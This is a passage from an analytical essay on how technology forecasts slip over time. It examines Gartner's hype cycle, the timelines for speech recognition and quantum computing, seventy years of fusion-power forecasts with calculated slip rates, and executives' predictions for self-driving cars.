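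Where a technology sits on the curve is also a matter of judgement. Gartner's analysts decide by consensus, based mainly on the amount of hype in the early stages and on performance and adoption later. They look at stock market activity, media citations and questions from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*.

### Long-fuse technologies

Linden and Fenn describe three speeds at which technologies go through the cycle. "Fast-track" technologies such as instant messaging take two to four years, "normal" ones take five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones take one or two decades. Many long-fuse technologies, they wrote, "seem to be perpetually emerging". Gartner had therefore noticed the pattern behind the fusion joke by 2003 and had some idea of its cause.

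They list six signs of a long fuse. The public may have a science-fiction fascination with the technology that far exceeds what it can do. The technology may need advances in basic science, with quantum computing among their examples. It may face regulation or user resistance. It may depend on infrastructure that does not exist yet, such as a distribution network for fuel cells, or on scarce skills. Companies may also have to reorganise their work to use it. EDUCAUSE's panel members gave several of the same reasons in 2019 for the slow spread of games and adaptive learning.

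Linden and Fenn's examples of perpetual emergence were biometrics, artificial intelligence and video on demand. All three eventually emerged, and people now unlock phones with a fingerprint, stream films at home and ask chatbots for help with work. This would have been hard to predict from the paper. They also listed video on demand among the "ghost" technologies, which basically work but attract too few users. Ghosts usually stay in the trough for a long time before they become obsolete or re-emerge, often as a feature of something else.

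The paper allows for several other exceptions. Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI and intelligent agents, go through the cycle repeatedly. Others merge, split, or disappear into other products. Each exception is reasonable, but together they cover almost anything that could happen to a technology, which makes it hard to say what would be evidence against the curve.

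Gartner's view of the usual speed has also changed. Its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last from 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management, the practice and software of keeping track of customers, took about 20. If that is typical, most technologies should spend their first years on the chart in the "more than 10 years" band.

### Tests of the curve

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, so he did one himself in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), using the yearly charts for emerging technologies from 1995 on. Technologies on the 1995 chart fared differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace, while emergent computing disappeared from public view. Mullany concluded that "we're terrible at making predictions". His sixth lesson, which Boing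 Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes, is that some technologies "keep receding into the future". His main examples were quantum computing and brain–computer interfaces, which let people control machines by thought. He wrote that they seemed just as much like science fiction each time they appeared on the chart, though he was sure this would change at some point.

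*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work by tracking technologies' placements on Gartner's hype cycle from year to year. It found that "maybe a fifth" went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again.

If every technology that climbs out of the trough goes on to wide adoption, then about half of all technologies enter it, because 20% complete the cycle and 40% of those that enter the trough recover (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). The other half spread without a slump, as the column says cloud computing did, or vanished earlier, or had not yet reached the trough when The Economist counted.

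The Economist asked because shares in the Western firms leading AI had fallen 10% from their peak the month before, and some technologists were citing the hype cycle as a reason to expect a recovery. If only four in ten technologies recover from the trough, being in the trough is a poor reason to expect one. Railways and the internet did follow the pattern, with a crash followed by wide use of what investors had paid for, but they are famous partly because they recovered. The argument soon became unnecessary for AI. In October 2026 Gartner described investment in AI as still strong, though the returns were uneven.

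The six-in-ten figure probably overstates failure. A technology that entered the trough shortly before the count may need more time, especially if it matures slowly. A technology that leaves the chart, like one that leaves the Horizon list, may have succeeded, failed or changed its name. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say anything definitive about the data because they are "vibe-based".

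Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found mismatches with what Gartner had reported. They still suggested looking for patterns of peak, disappointment and recovery within other models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, reached a more favourable result, at least as later researchers have reported it. They used six indices to rank 151 technologies from the charts of 2008 to 2017. Augmented reality, human augmentation and quantum computing ranked highest, followed by speech recognition. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites the study as showing that most of the 151 pass through all five stages before they are widely accepted.

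The ten charts could hardly show that, because Gartner estimates that a long-fuse technology needs one or two decades, and even a normal one that entered after 2012 would not have finished by 2017. Two of the three leading technologies, human augmentation and quantum computing, were still in the first stage of the 2014 chart, more than ten years from the mainstream (The Register, 2014). Since the ranking was calculated from Gartner's placements, a high position may mean only that Gartner featured a technology often or prominently. It is not evidence that the technology succeeded or that Gartner placed it correctly.

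Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they counted. The Economist looked at how technologies ended up, while Kaivo-Oja and colleagues ranked them by where Gartner had put them. Gartner's analysts have to place each technology somewhere on the curve, so one that moves a little to the right each year will seem to follow it, whatever the public thinks of the technology. Studies that rely on these placements should therefore lean towards finding hype cycles. The Economist used Gartner's data, as did Dedehayir and Steinert, and both still found problems with the pattern, which makes their results more convincing.

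Truong notes that few researchers have systematically validated the model with real-time data. The counts above concern the shape of the curve. The best evidence on the years-to-plateau estimates comes from following individual technologies.

### Speech recognition

The 1995 chart placed speech recognition close to the plateau. Mullany counted it among the technologies "we thought were almost baked" that took decades longer to mature.

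Early speech recognition programs worked, but not well. WHYY's *Believe the hype* describes Eliot Spindel, who became quadriplegic after an accident in 1985 and needed a way to write software without typing. The first programs were a revelation to him, but he had to pause between words. Later he could speak a whole sentence at once.

By 2003 Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope of enlightenment in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers. They also cited it as an example of the science-fiction fascination that marks slow-maturing ("long-fuse") technologies. Gartner had earlier treated speech recognition as nearly mature, so on the desktop it had moved backwards along a curve that is supposed to run one way. Gartner now treated the technology, at least partly, as one that might need another decade.

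Speech recognition was still among the 44 technologies on the 2005 chart, described in Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005). It was on the 2012 chart too. IT Business Edge's *2012's 'Tipping Point' Technologies* said that many of that chart's entries had been "emerging" for years and were starting to become commonplace. WHYY reported that by about 2014 speech recognition was the only technology on the plateau.

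If being close to the plateau in 1995 meant being at most five years away, the predicted date was 2000 or earlier. The technology arrived around 2014, so the date would have moved at least 14 years in 19, a slip rate of at least 0.74. This is close to the two-thirds for the James Webb telescope, though the telescope's dates come from a published schedule and the 1995 date is a guess about what a position on a curve meant.

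In 2026 speech recognition is an ordinary feature of phones, cars and video calls. Whether the 1995 placement was a bad forecast depends partly on which kind of speech recognition the analysts had in mind. Software that recognised separate words was already on sale and may have seemed to need only a few improvements. Recognising anyone's natural speech in a noisy room was a much harder problem.

### Quantum computing and the open-ended band

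Quantum computers should be vastly faster than ordinary machines for some problems. In 2000, Gartner estimated that quantum computing was more than ten years away. The estimate was the same on the 2012 chart, according to SmartData Collective, and on the 2014 chart, according to The Register.

All three forecasts for quantum computing were right, even though it looks like a technology that never gets any closer and Mullany used it as his main example. The 2000 forecast put its arrival at the plateau after 2010, the 2012 forecast after 2022, and the 2014 forecast after 2024. As of December 2026, it has still not reached the plateau.

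They were right because the last band, "more than 10 years", has no upper limit. If a technology's predicted date does not move, it can stay in any other band only for as many years as that band spans.

| Years to plateau | What would prove it wrong | Longest stay if the date does not move |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Late arrival | 2 years |
| 2 to 5 | Early or late arrival | 3 years |
| 5 to 10 | Early or late arrival | 5 years |
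| More than 10 | Early arrival only | No limit |

If a technology spends six years in the five-to-ten-year band, its forecast date must have slipped, because the band is only five years wide. A technology can stay that long in the top band, more than ten years, without any slip. An analyst who had always expected quantum computing in 2040 would have put it there in 2000, 2012 and 2014, with a slip rate of 0. An analyst who had always thought it was 15 years away would have done the same, with a slip rate of 1. Because the published label is the same in both cases, a reader cannot tell a steady forecast of a distant date from one that moves back a year every year.

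The width of the other bands can also make a predicted date seem to jump. APMdigest's *Gartner Releases 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012) reported that Gartner had moved consumerization, the spread of consumer devices and services into offices, from the "five to ten years" band in 2011 to the "two to five years" band in 2012. An unchanged prediction of 2016 or 2017 would fit both bands.

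A forecast of "more than ten years" is wrong only if the technology arrives sooner. Moeck and colleagues tried to show that this was happening with 3D printing in college classrooms, which Gartner had placed in that band in July 2014. They reviewed the teaching literature up to the first half of 2018 and concluded that the technology would be widespread well before the middle of the 2020s. They cited the many lecturers who had published methods for printing models of molecules and crystals. This shows that enthusiasts could print the models, but not how many classrooms did so. The reviewers were hardly neutral, since they made such models themselves and one worked for a manufacturer of 3D printers. Their review also showed how much room the chart leaves for interpretation. They thought classroom 3D printing might be in the trough based on the number of papers, but could just as well be on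 the slope based on the maturity of the methods.

Quantum computing has changed a good deal since the charts of the 2010s. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. The result suggests reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought. In December Quantinuum reported a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios, with graphics processors working out the errors while the calculation ran (Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine with 70 logical qubits that took 15 minutes to do work that would take ordinary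 supercomputers years.

Adoption is much further behind these advances in capability. Gartner's *What CIOs Need to Know About Quantum Computing Readiness Now* estimates that production-grade, fault-tolerant systems are five to ten years away, and says that companies already use quantum computers over the internet for experiments in areas such as molecular modelling. In August 2026 Gartner predicted that no company would be running AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028, and that quantum computing would most likely not be ready for production AI work this decade.

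Many of Gartner's potential clients are more hopeful than Gartner. In a survey by S&P Global (2026), 35.8% of IT leaders expected quantum computing to produce material business value within one to three years. Both could be right, because a few profitable uses would count as material business value, while a production-grade system is harder to achieve and the plateau is harder still.

A forecast of five to ten years can at least be wrong in either direction, since the technology could arrive earlier or later. If Gartner keeps to this estimate, counted from 2026, production-grade machines should appear between 2031 and 2036. Repeating the same estimate in 2032 would mean the date had slipped.

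## Fusion power

Gartner's forecasts for quantum computing were open-ended, but fusion forecasters named dates, and seventy years of them survive.

A fusion plant would make electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. Nearly all designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so enough of them fuse only at about 150 million °C, according to *Nuclear fusion* (Windridge, 2018). At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Magnetic machines use fields to keep a thin plasma away from the walls, and the most successful type is the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Inertial machines usually fire lasers at a pellet of fuel, compressing it so strongly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

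Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and helps keep the plasma hot, and a neutron, which carries four-fifths into the wall. The wall has to turn that energy into heat for a turbine and survive the bombardment for years. Because tritium fuel does not occur naturally in useful amounts, the wall also has to breed it by letting neutrons strike lithium.

### Gain and the Lawson criterion

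In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma has to be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through his reasoning. Every reaction needs two nuclei to meet, so fusion heating rises with the square of the density. The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to density times temperature, and it leaks away over a period called the energy confinement time. If heating has to match leakage, one factor of density cancels, and what remains is a minimum value for density × confinement time that depends only on the temperature. This is the Lawson criterion. Researchers often multiply in the temperature as well and quote a single number, the *triple product*:

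triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

The triple product is a rough guide, because the same value can correspond to different energy gains. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, set a record for gain in laser fusion without setting one for the triple product.

*Scientific gain* is the fusion power divided by the heating power that reaches the plasma or target from outside. A gain of 1 is called breakeven. *Engineering gain* is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run itself. Leaving out smaller losses, the two are related like this:

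engineering gain = heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

Suppose a fusion plant's heaters turn half of their electricity into plasma heat and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat back into electricity. At a scientific gain of 4, the plant only just powers itself. At 20, it sells 3.2 units of electricity for every unit it uses. If the heater is a 5% efficient laser, the plant needs a scientific gain of 49 to power itself, and even at 100 it sells only about one unit per unit used. These efficiencies are invented, but they show why Wurzel and Hsu think practical plants will probably need gains of at least 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

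A plant with enough engineering gain could still fail as a business if it broke down often, cost too much or could not get a licence. Wurzel and Hsu give economics and social acceptance the same importance as energy gain. A forecast of "fusion" can therefore refer to breakeven, a demonstration plant that supplies some electricity or a plant that makes money, and these milestones may be decades apart.

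### Seventy years of dates

Most of the American dates below come from Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, who read 42 years of committee reports for the Congressional Research Service. The 1968 entry is from Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. David Rose, a fusion scientist, thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 to reach the grid. The European dates are among 45 statements collected by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

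| Year | Forecaster | Arrival threshold | Predicted date | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference | A method of controlling fusion | By 1975 | Up to 20 |
| 1964 | RAND science panel (median) | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 22 |
| 1967 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1977–78 | 10–11 |
| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
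| 1971 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1980 | 9 |
| 1974 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Demonstration plant | Late 1990s | About 24 |
| 1976 | US Energy Research and Development Administration | Demonstration plant | 2005–2010 | 29–34 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | US Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 2024–2034 | 40–50 |
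| 1990 | Advisers to the Department of Energy | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 2012 | European fusion programme | Demonstration plant | By 2050 | Up to 38 |
| 2018 | Optimists cited by Temming | First plants on the grid | 2040 or later | At least 22 |
| 2019 | European fusion programme | Demonstration plant | 2050s | 31–40 |
| 2022 | Turchi | Commercially viable reactor | Possibly after 2072 | Over 50 |

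The next table pairs forecasts that use the same threshold. It takes the midpoint of each range and treats "late 1990s" as 1998. It also includes Turchi's rule that a fusion reactor is always as many years away as the research programme is old, counting from 1951, when the American programme began.

| Series | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific feasibility, US | 1967: 1977.5 | 1971: 1980 | 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.6 |
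| Demonstration plant, US | 1974: 1998 | 1990: 2025 | 27 ÷ 16 = 1.7 |
| Power on the grid | 1968: 1998 | 2018: 2040 or later | 42 ÷ 50 = 0.8 or more |
| Turchi's rule | 1961: 1971 | 1971: 1991 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |

The American forecasts for a demonstration plant are the best series because they came from successive versions of the same government programme. The forecast date did not slip steadily. It moved nine or ten years later between 1974 and 1976, more than seven years earlier by 1980, and 25 years later in the 1980s. The grid dates come from different people, fifty years apart, so their slip rate is only a rough figure.

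Turchi's rule fits the documents for about forty years. For 1971 it gives a forecast date of 1991, a little earlier than Rose's range. For 1981 it gives 2011, between the date Congress had just set and the one the Department of Energy gave in 1984. For 1991 it gives 2031, against an official target of 2025. After that the rule no longer fits. By 2022 the programme was 71 years old, but hardly any researchers were saying that a first plant was 71 years away.

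Takeda and colleagues concluded that fusion was predicted to be 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. These figures match the curve they fitted for demonstration plants. The predicted dates are therefore about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, which means the date moved back by 1.9 years per year in the first decade, 0.95 in the second and 0 in the third. On this evidence, the predicted date stopped moving back around 2012.

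The evidence is thin, though. The 1992 point depends heavily on a remark from 1989, the collection's only statement about a demonstration plant from before 2000. About a dozen of the 45 entries just quote the joke, and the researchers counted the number in it as the writer's own estimate. When they fitted straight lines instead of curves, the distance shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but neither trend was statistically significant. Takeda also co-founded a fusion engineering company. The recent shift towards earlier dates is probably real, since governments and companies have published many dates in the 2030s and 2040s, but it could come from a change in who is making the forecasts rather than in how far away fusion is.

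### The funding defence

Many fusion researchers admit that the old predicted dates for fusion power were wrong and blame low funding. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that for much of the time governments funded fusion "at a sub-critical level". Funding rose sharply after the oil crisis of the 1970s and fell when oil became cheap again. On this view, the old dates were *conditional forecasts*, which hold only if a stated condition is met, and the funding they required never came.

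The strongest evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The agency's planners knew that other people would decide the budget, so the plan sets out five programmes, called Logics, with a date for each.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until then (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A steady but arbitrary level of research | Perhaps never | Not given |
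| II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Everything that could usefully be spent | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV would have produced a reactor twelve years sooner than Logic II and cost $1.4 billion less, because staff and laboratories would have needed funding for fewer years. But faster programmes needed more money each year. Spending under Logic III would have peaked at just over $1 billion a year in the mid-1990s, nearly seven times the 1976 budget.

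The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1980) made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national aim. Physics Today reported that it called for funding to double within seven years, but Congress never voted the money. Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues (1990) calculated in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* that spending had fallen to less than half its 1977 level, though even Logic II required it to rise. The United States had spent about $11 billion since the 1950s, of the $36 billion the 1976 plan implied (both in 1990 dollars). In effect it had chosen something like Logic I, for which the planners had promised no results.

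The same thing happened to the next set of dates. Dean, who had chaired the 1976 planning committee, recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the advisers who set the 2025 target assumed a budget of $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and $225 million the next, and told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the science instead of a schedule. The programme then stopped setting a target date.

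Conditional forecasts can produce a slip rate of 1 without anyone making a mistake. If a plant would take 30 years from the day the money arrives, an honest forecaster will say "30 years" every year until the money arrives. The rate can go above 1 when budgets fall. Baldwin and colleagues estimated that $18 billion remained to be spent, which would take 30 years at about $600 million a year and gives their date of 2020. At the 1997 level of $225 million a year, it would take 80 years. Budget cuts may also delay fusion by more than this calculation suggests. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that many colleagues left the field when funding ran out and did not come back when it returned.

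### Where the funding defence falls short

A forecast can be excused if its conditions were not met, but that does not show it would otherwise have come true. The 1976 planners were more careful about this than some people who now cite them. They wrote that the pace would depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding. With the same aggressive budget, their optimistic case for the tokamak gave a date of 1995 and their pessimistic case 2005, and in another case the results were so poor that the programme would have to stop and reassess. In 1979 Congress's auditors at the GAO warned that fusion was still in basic research and that it was too early to assume all the problems had been identified. Congress nevertheless declared in the 1980 act that only money, and no technical barrier, was limiting progress.

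Machines that did get their funding are a fairer test of the forecasts. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was the largest project the American programme had ever undertaken, and Congress expected it to give the first major demonstration of breakeven. It was completed in the early 1980s and by 1988 had reached conditions equivalent to a gain of about 0.5. In the 1990s it ran on deuterium–tritium fuel, still without breaking even. The result was impressive but fell short of the forecast, and a lack of money for later machines doesn't explain the shortfall.

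NIF is a similar case. The laser belongs to the nuclear weapons programme, which Dean says fared much better than magnetic fusion. In 2004 he wrote that its builders aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010, meaning that the fuel would heat itself faster than it cooled. Ignition with a net energy gain came in December 2022, so the project took eighteen years from 2004 instead of six, despite being well funded. The date slipped twelve years in eighteen, a rate of two-thirds, the same as for the James Webb telescope.

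Both funding and technical problems have delayed ITER, the international tokamak in France. In 1990 Baldwin and colleagues thought it might operate soon after the turn of the century. The early delay was mostly about money. ITER's partners could not agree on paying for construction in the 1990s, and the United States withdrew in 1998 before rejoining later. But ITER has been under construction since 2010 with seven members contributing, and its dates have continued to slip. In 2018 managers expected a first plasma in 2025. In July 2024 they announced a schedule with research operation starting in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. They blamed the pandemic and the need to repair faults in large components, including parts of the vacuum vessel.

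ITER's slip rate depends heavily on which milestone is measured. Between 2018 and 2024, the planned start of operation moved back nine years, from 2025 to 2034, a rate of 1.5. But the 2025 plan was for a brief test of an unfinished machine, while the 2034 plan is for a more complete one. The planned date for deuterium–tritium operation, which matters more for energy, moved back four years between 2016 and 2024, from 2035 to 2039, a rate of 0.5. Between 1990 and 2024, the planned start of operation moved back a little over thirty years.

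Materials and tritium are harder to classify. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told Gizmodo that the biggest obstacle is finding materials that withstand the heat and radiation for years, and that nobody has yet bred, extracted and recycled tritium at the rate a commercial plant needs. The planners of 1976 knew about both problems. They listed 21 areas of work, and materials and tritium were among the 17 that were not mainly physics. More money would have paid for test facilities and probably brought answers sooner, but those answers might not have been good ones, so the 1998 date cannot be taken as what would have happened.

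Paul Thomas, who worked on the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England, was one of two researchers who said in 1988 that the next generation of experiments should reach ignition. Thirty years later he told Windridge that the optimism "has been rather thoroughly dissipated", and that people had underestimated the scale of the job and the difficulty of getting funding. His explanation seems about right. Lack of funding explains most of why the American date moved back in the 1980s and 1990s, but the dates were probably too early even for a well-funded programme.

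### Progress in the machines

The forecast dates for fusion power moved later while the experiments improved quickly. According to Baldwin and colleagues, magnetic machines increased their scientific gain more than 10,000-fold in the fifteen years to 1990, measured as the gain they would have had with deuterium–tritium fuel. Over roughly the same period, the date for a demonstration plant moved from 1998, in the planners' main case, to 2020. It slipped 22 years in 14, a rate of 1.6 years per year. The fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100 million-fold over twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts in the mid-1990s (Nuclear News, 2002).

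The 10,000-fold improvement brought a power plant closer, but it had little effect on the predicted date because forecasters had already counted on progress of that kind and funding for the next machines did not come through. Besides gain, a plant needs a plasma that burns for months, walls that last and a fuel supply, and there was much less progress on those.

Progress in magnetic fusion then stalled. JET reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997, which was still the record when Windridge wrote in 2018. As of August 2026, no magnetic machine had passed breakeven. Researchers had no larger tokamak to move on to because ITER was unfinished and the American and European alternatives of the 1980s had been dropped or postponed.

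Laser fusion has moved faster. In NIF's December 2022 shot, 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. The IAEA (2023), the United Nations' nuclear agency, reported a higher gain from a July 2023 shot, and a shot in April 2025 reached a gain of about 4. Tammy Ma of Livermore, the laboratory that runs NIF, told Gizmodo in May 2026 that NIF had achieved ignition ten times.

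A gain of 4 is still far below the 100 or so that a laser plant probably needs. Gain also excludes the energy lost in the laser itself. Sutter's *We've been 'close' to achieving fusion power for 50 years* notes that less than 1% of the energy the facility used in 2022 reached the fuel. With a laser that inefficient and a turbine converting 40% of the heat, a gain of 4 would return less than 2% of the electricity used. More efficient lasers exist, and NIF's designers built it for weapons research rather than efficiency. But NIF fires one to three times a day, and a power plant would need about ten shots a second, some 300,000 to 900,000 times as many.

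Forecasts about fusion physics have been more accurate than forecasts about fusion power. Researchers achieved ignition later than predicted, but no one has yet built a fusion machine that produces net electricity.

Turchi suggests that experience didn't improve the forecasts because predictions depend more on enthusiasm than on facts until a technology gets past its exploratory stage. Electric rocket engines got through that stage because engineers could build one, test it and try again quickly. Fusion machines are so large and expensive that a researcher may see only two or three generations of them in a career, so forecasters have few earlier results to correct their predictions. A forecaster who knew only the programme's age would arrive at much the same dates as Turchi's rule.

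### The companies' dates

Fusion now has substantial private funding. Romero Talamás counts more than 50 fusion companies, most of them less than ten years old, and Paz-Soldan's chart shows their cumulative funding at about $7 billion in 2024. If a shortage of money was the main reason earlier target dates slipped, the best-funded companies should keep to their dates better than the government did.

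Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. SPARC's stronger superconducting magnets allow it to be much smaller than ITER. It is meant to reach a gain of at least 2, and the company plans a power plant, ARC, in Virginia. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reported the latest investment in July.

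The company's record is mixed, though better than the government's. In 2021 it expected SPARC to be running in 2025. By January 2026 the date was 2027, a slip rate of a little under 0.5. In an August post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) argued that SPARC, which had not yet passed breakeven, would be the second machine ever to do so.

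The date for the power plant has moved less. When MIT announced the project in 2018, the goal was a working pilot plant within 15 years, or by 2033. August (2026), in *Less Than 10 Years?*, reported in June that Commonwealth had applied to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s. The slip rate is 0 if the plant connects in 2033 and 0.75 if it connects in 2039. An application to a grid operator is a better sign than a press release because it commits the company to paperwork and expense. Five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, described in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026), are another good sign, although SPARC still has to show that the predictions hold in a real plasma.

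In 2023 Helion, a company based in Washington state, agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Its machine collides two plasmas, compresses them with magnets and recovers electricity directly from the changing magnetic field, without a steam turbine. Wurzel and Hsu note that a system needs less gain if it can recover the energy used for heating, so the approach is reasonable in principle. But Helion intends to burn deuterium with helium-3, which needs more extreme conditions than deuterium–tritium fuel.

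Helion had already missed its 2024 date for demonstrating net electricity with its Polaris prototype, a target it set in 2021. Polaris only began operating at the end of 2024. In June 2026 the company raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). On 8 September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was quietly hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later investors added $35 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026), whose headline also mentioned uncertainty over the Microsoft timeline. Later that month, TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still gave 2028 as the plan for Orion, the plant Helion is building at Malaga, Washington. If that date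 moved to 2030 before the end of 2026, the slip rate since the Microsoft agreement would be about 0.7.

Opinion outside the companies is divided. Romero Talamás, who does have a company of his own, thinks a machine will produce net electricity within about ten years. Paz-Soldan speaks of a "decadal timescale" for pilot plants but does not promise them in ten years. Sutter gives fusion power a 10% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 10% chance of never arriving, odds he calls unscientific. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes the publicity for commercial fusion in 10 to 20 years. Some of the disagreement is about which milestone to forecast, since a pilot plant could produce net electricity in 2036 even if commercial fusion does not arrive before 2046.

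## Self-driving cars

Unlike fusion power plants, which nobody has built, self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so we can compare the old forecasts with a working service. How accurate those forecasts were depends heavily on what each forecaster meant by "self-driving".

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person has to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city or dry weather. A level 5 car has no such limits and can drive anywhere a human could.

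The forecast "self-driving cars by 2020" could mean a level 4 taxi in one suburb or a level 5 car in every garage. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. That fulfilled the forecast in the first sense, but the second still hasn't come true. The levels also don't measure adoption, since a company can reach level 4 with ten cars.

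The everyday meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year's Day since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that people used to mean a family car with nobody driving it, either inside or remotely. Now they mostly mean a taxi service.

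### Forecasts from 2012 to 2021

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project until 2016, John Zimmer was president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Elon Musk runs Tesla. Urmson's date and Musk's dates up to 2019 come from a May 2019 blog post by Brooks, which quotes the journalist Victor Luckerson. The other dates come from company announcements and public remarks.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Due | Forecast distance |
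|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | 5 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several autonomous models ready for the market | 2020 | 7 |
| 2015 | Urmson | Driverless cars so plentiful that his son needs no licence | 2020 | 5 |
| 2015 | Musk | "Complete autonomy" in Teslas, with regulatory approval a year later | 2017 | 2 |
| 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | 1 |
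| 2016 | Zimmer | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | 5 |
| 2016 | Ford | A high-volume level 4 car, without a steering wheel, in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | 5 |
| 2017 | General Motors | A commercial robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | 2 |
| 2017 | Musk | People can safely sleep in their moving Teslas | 2019 | 2 |
| 2019 | Musk | A million Teslas on the road that need nobody's attention | 2020 | 1 |
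| 2021 | Musk | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than a person | 2021 | Under 1 |

Only Brin's date is defensible, because Waymo began giving rides to selected families near Phoenix in April 2017, though with an employee in the driver's seat. The other predictions did not come true by their dates. Brooks keeps a longer chart of twenty predictions by executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his assessment none had come true.

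Those eighteen forecasts were far from independent, because the executives had seen the same demonstrations, competed for the same engineers and investors, and read each other's announcements. The eighteen misses are therefore closer to a single shared mistake. If the forecasts had been independent, each with even odds, the chance of all of them missing would have been one in 262,144.

Musk is the only one who has made a long series of forecasts about roughly the same thing, a Tesla that needs no attention from the person inside. He made the latest this month, when he told shareholders he was 99% sure that unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Minutes later, he was much more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi.

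| Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: 2017 | 2017: 2019 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| 2017: 2019 | 2019: 2020 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| 2019: 2020 | 2021: 2021 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
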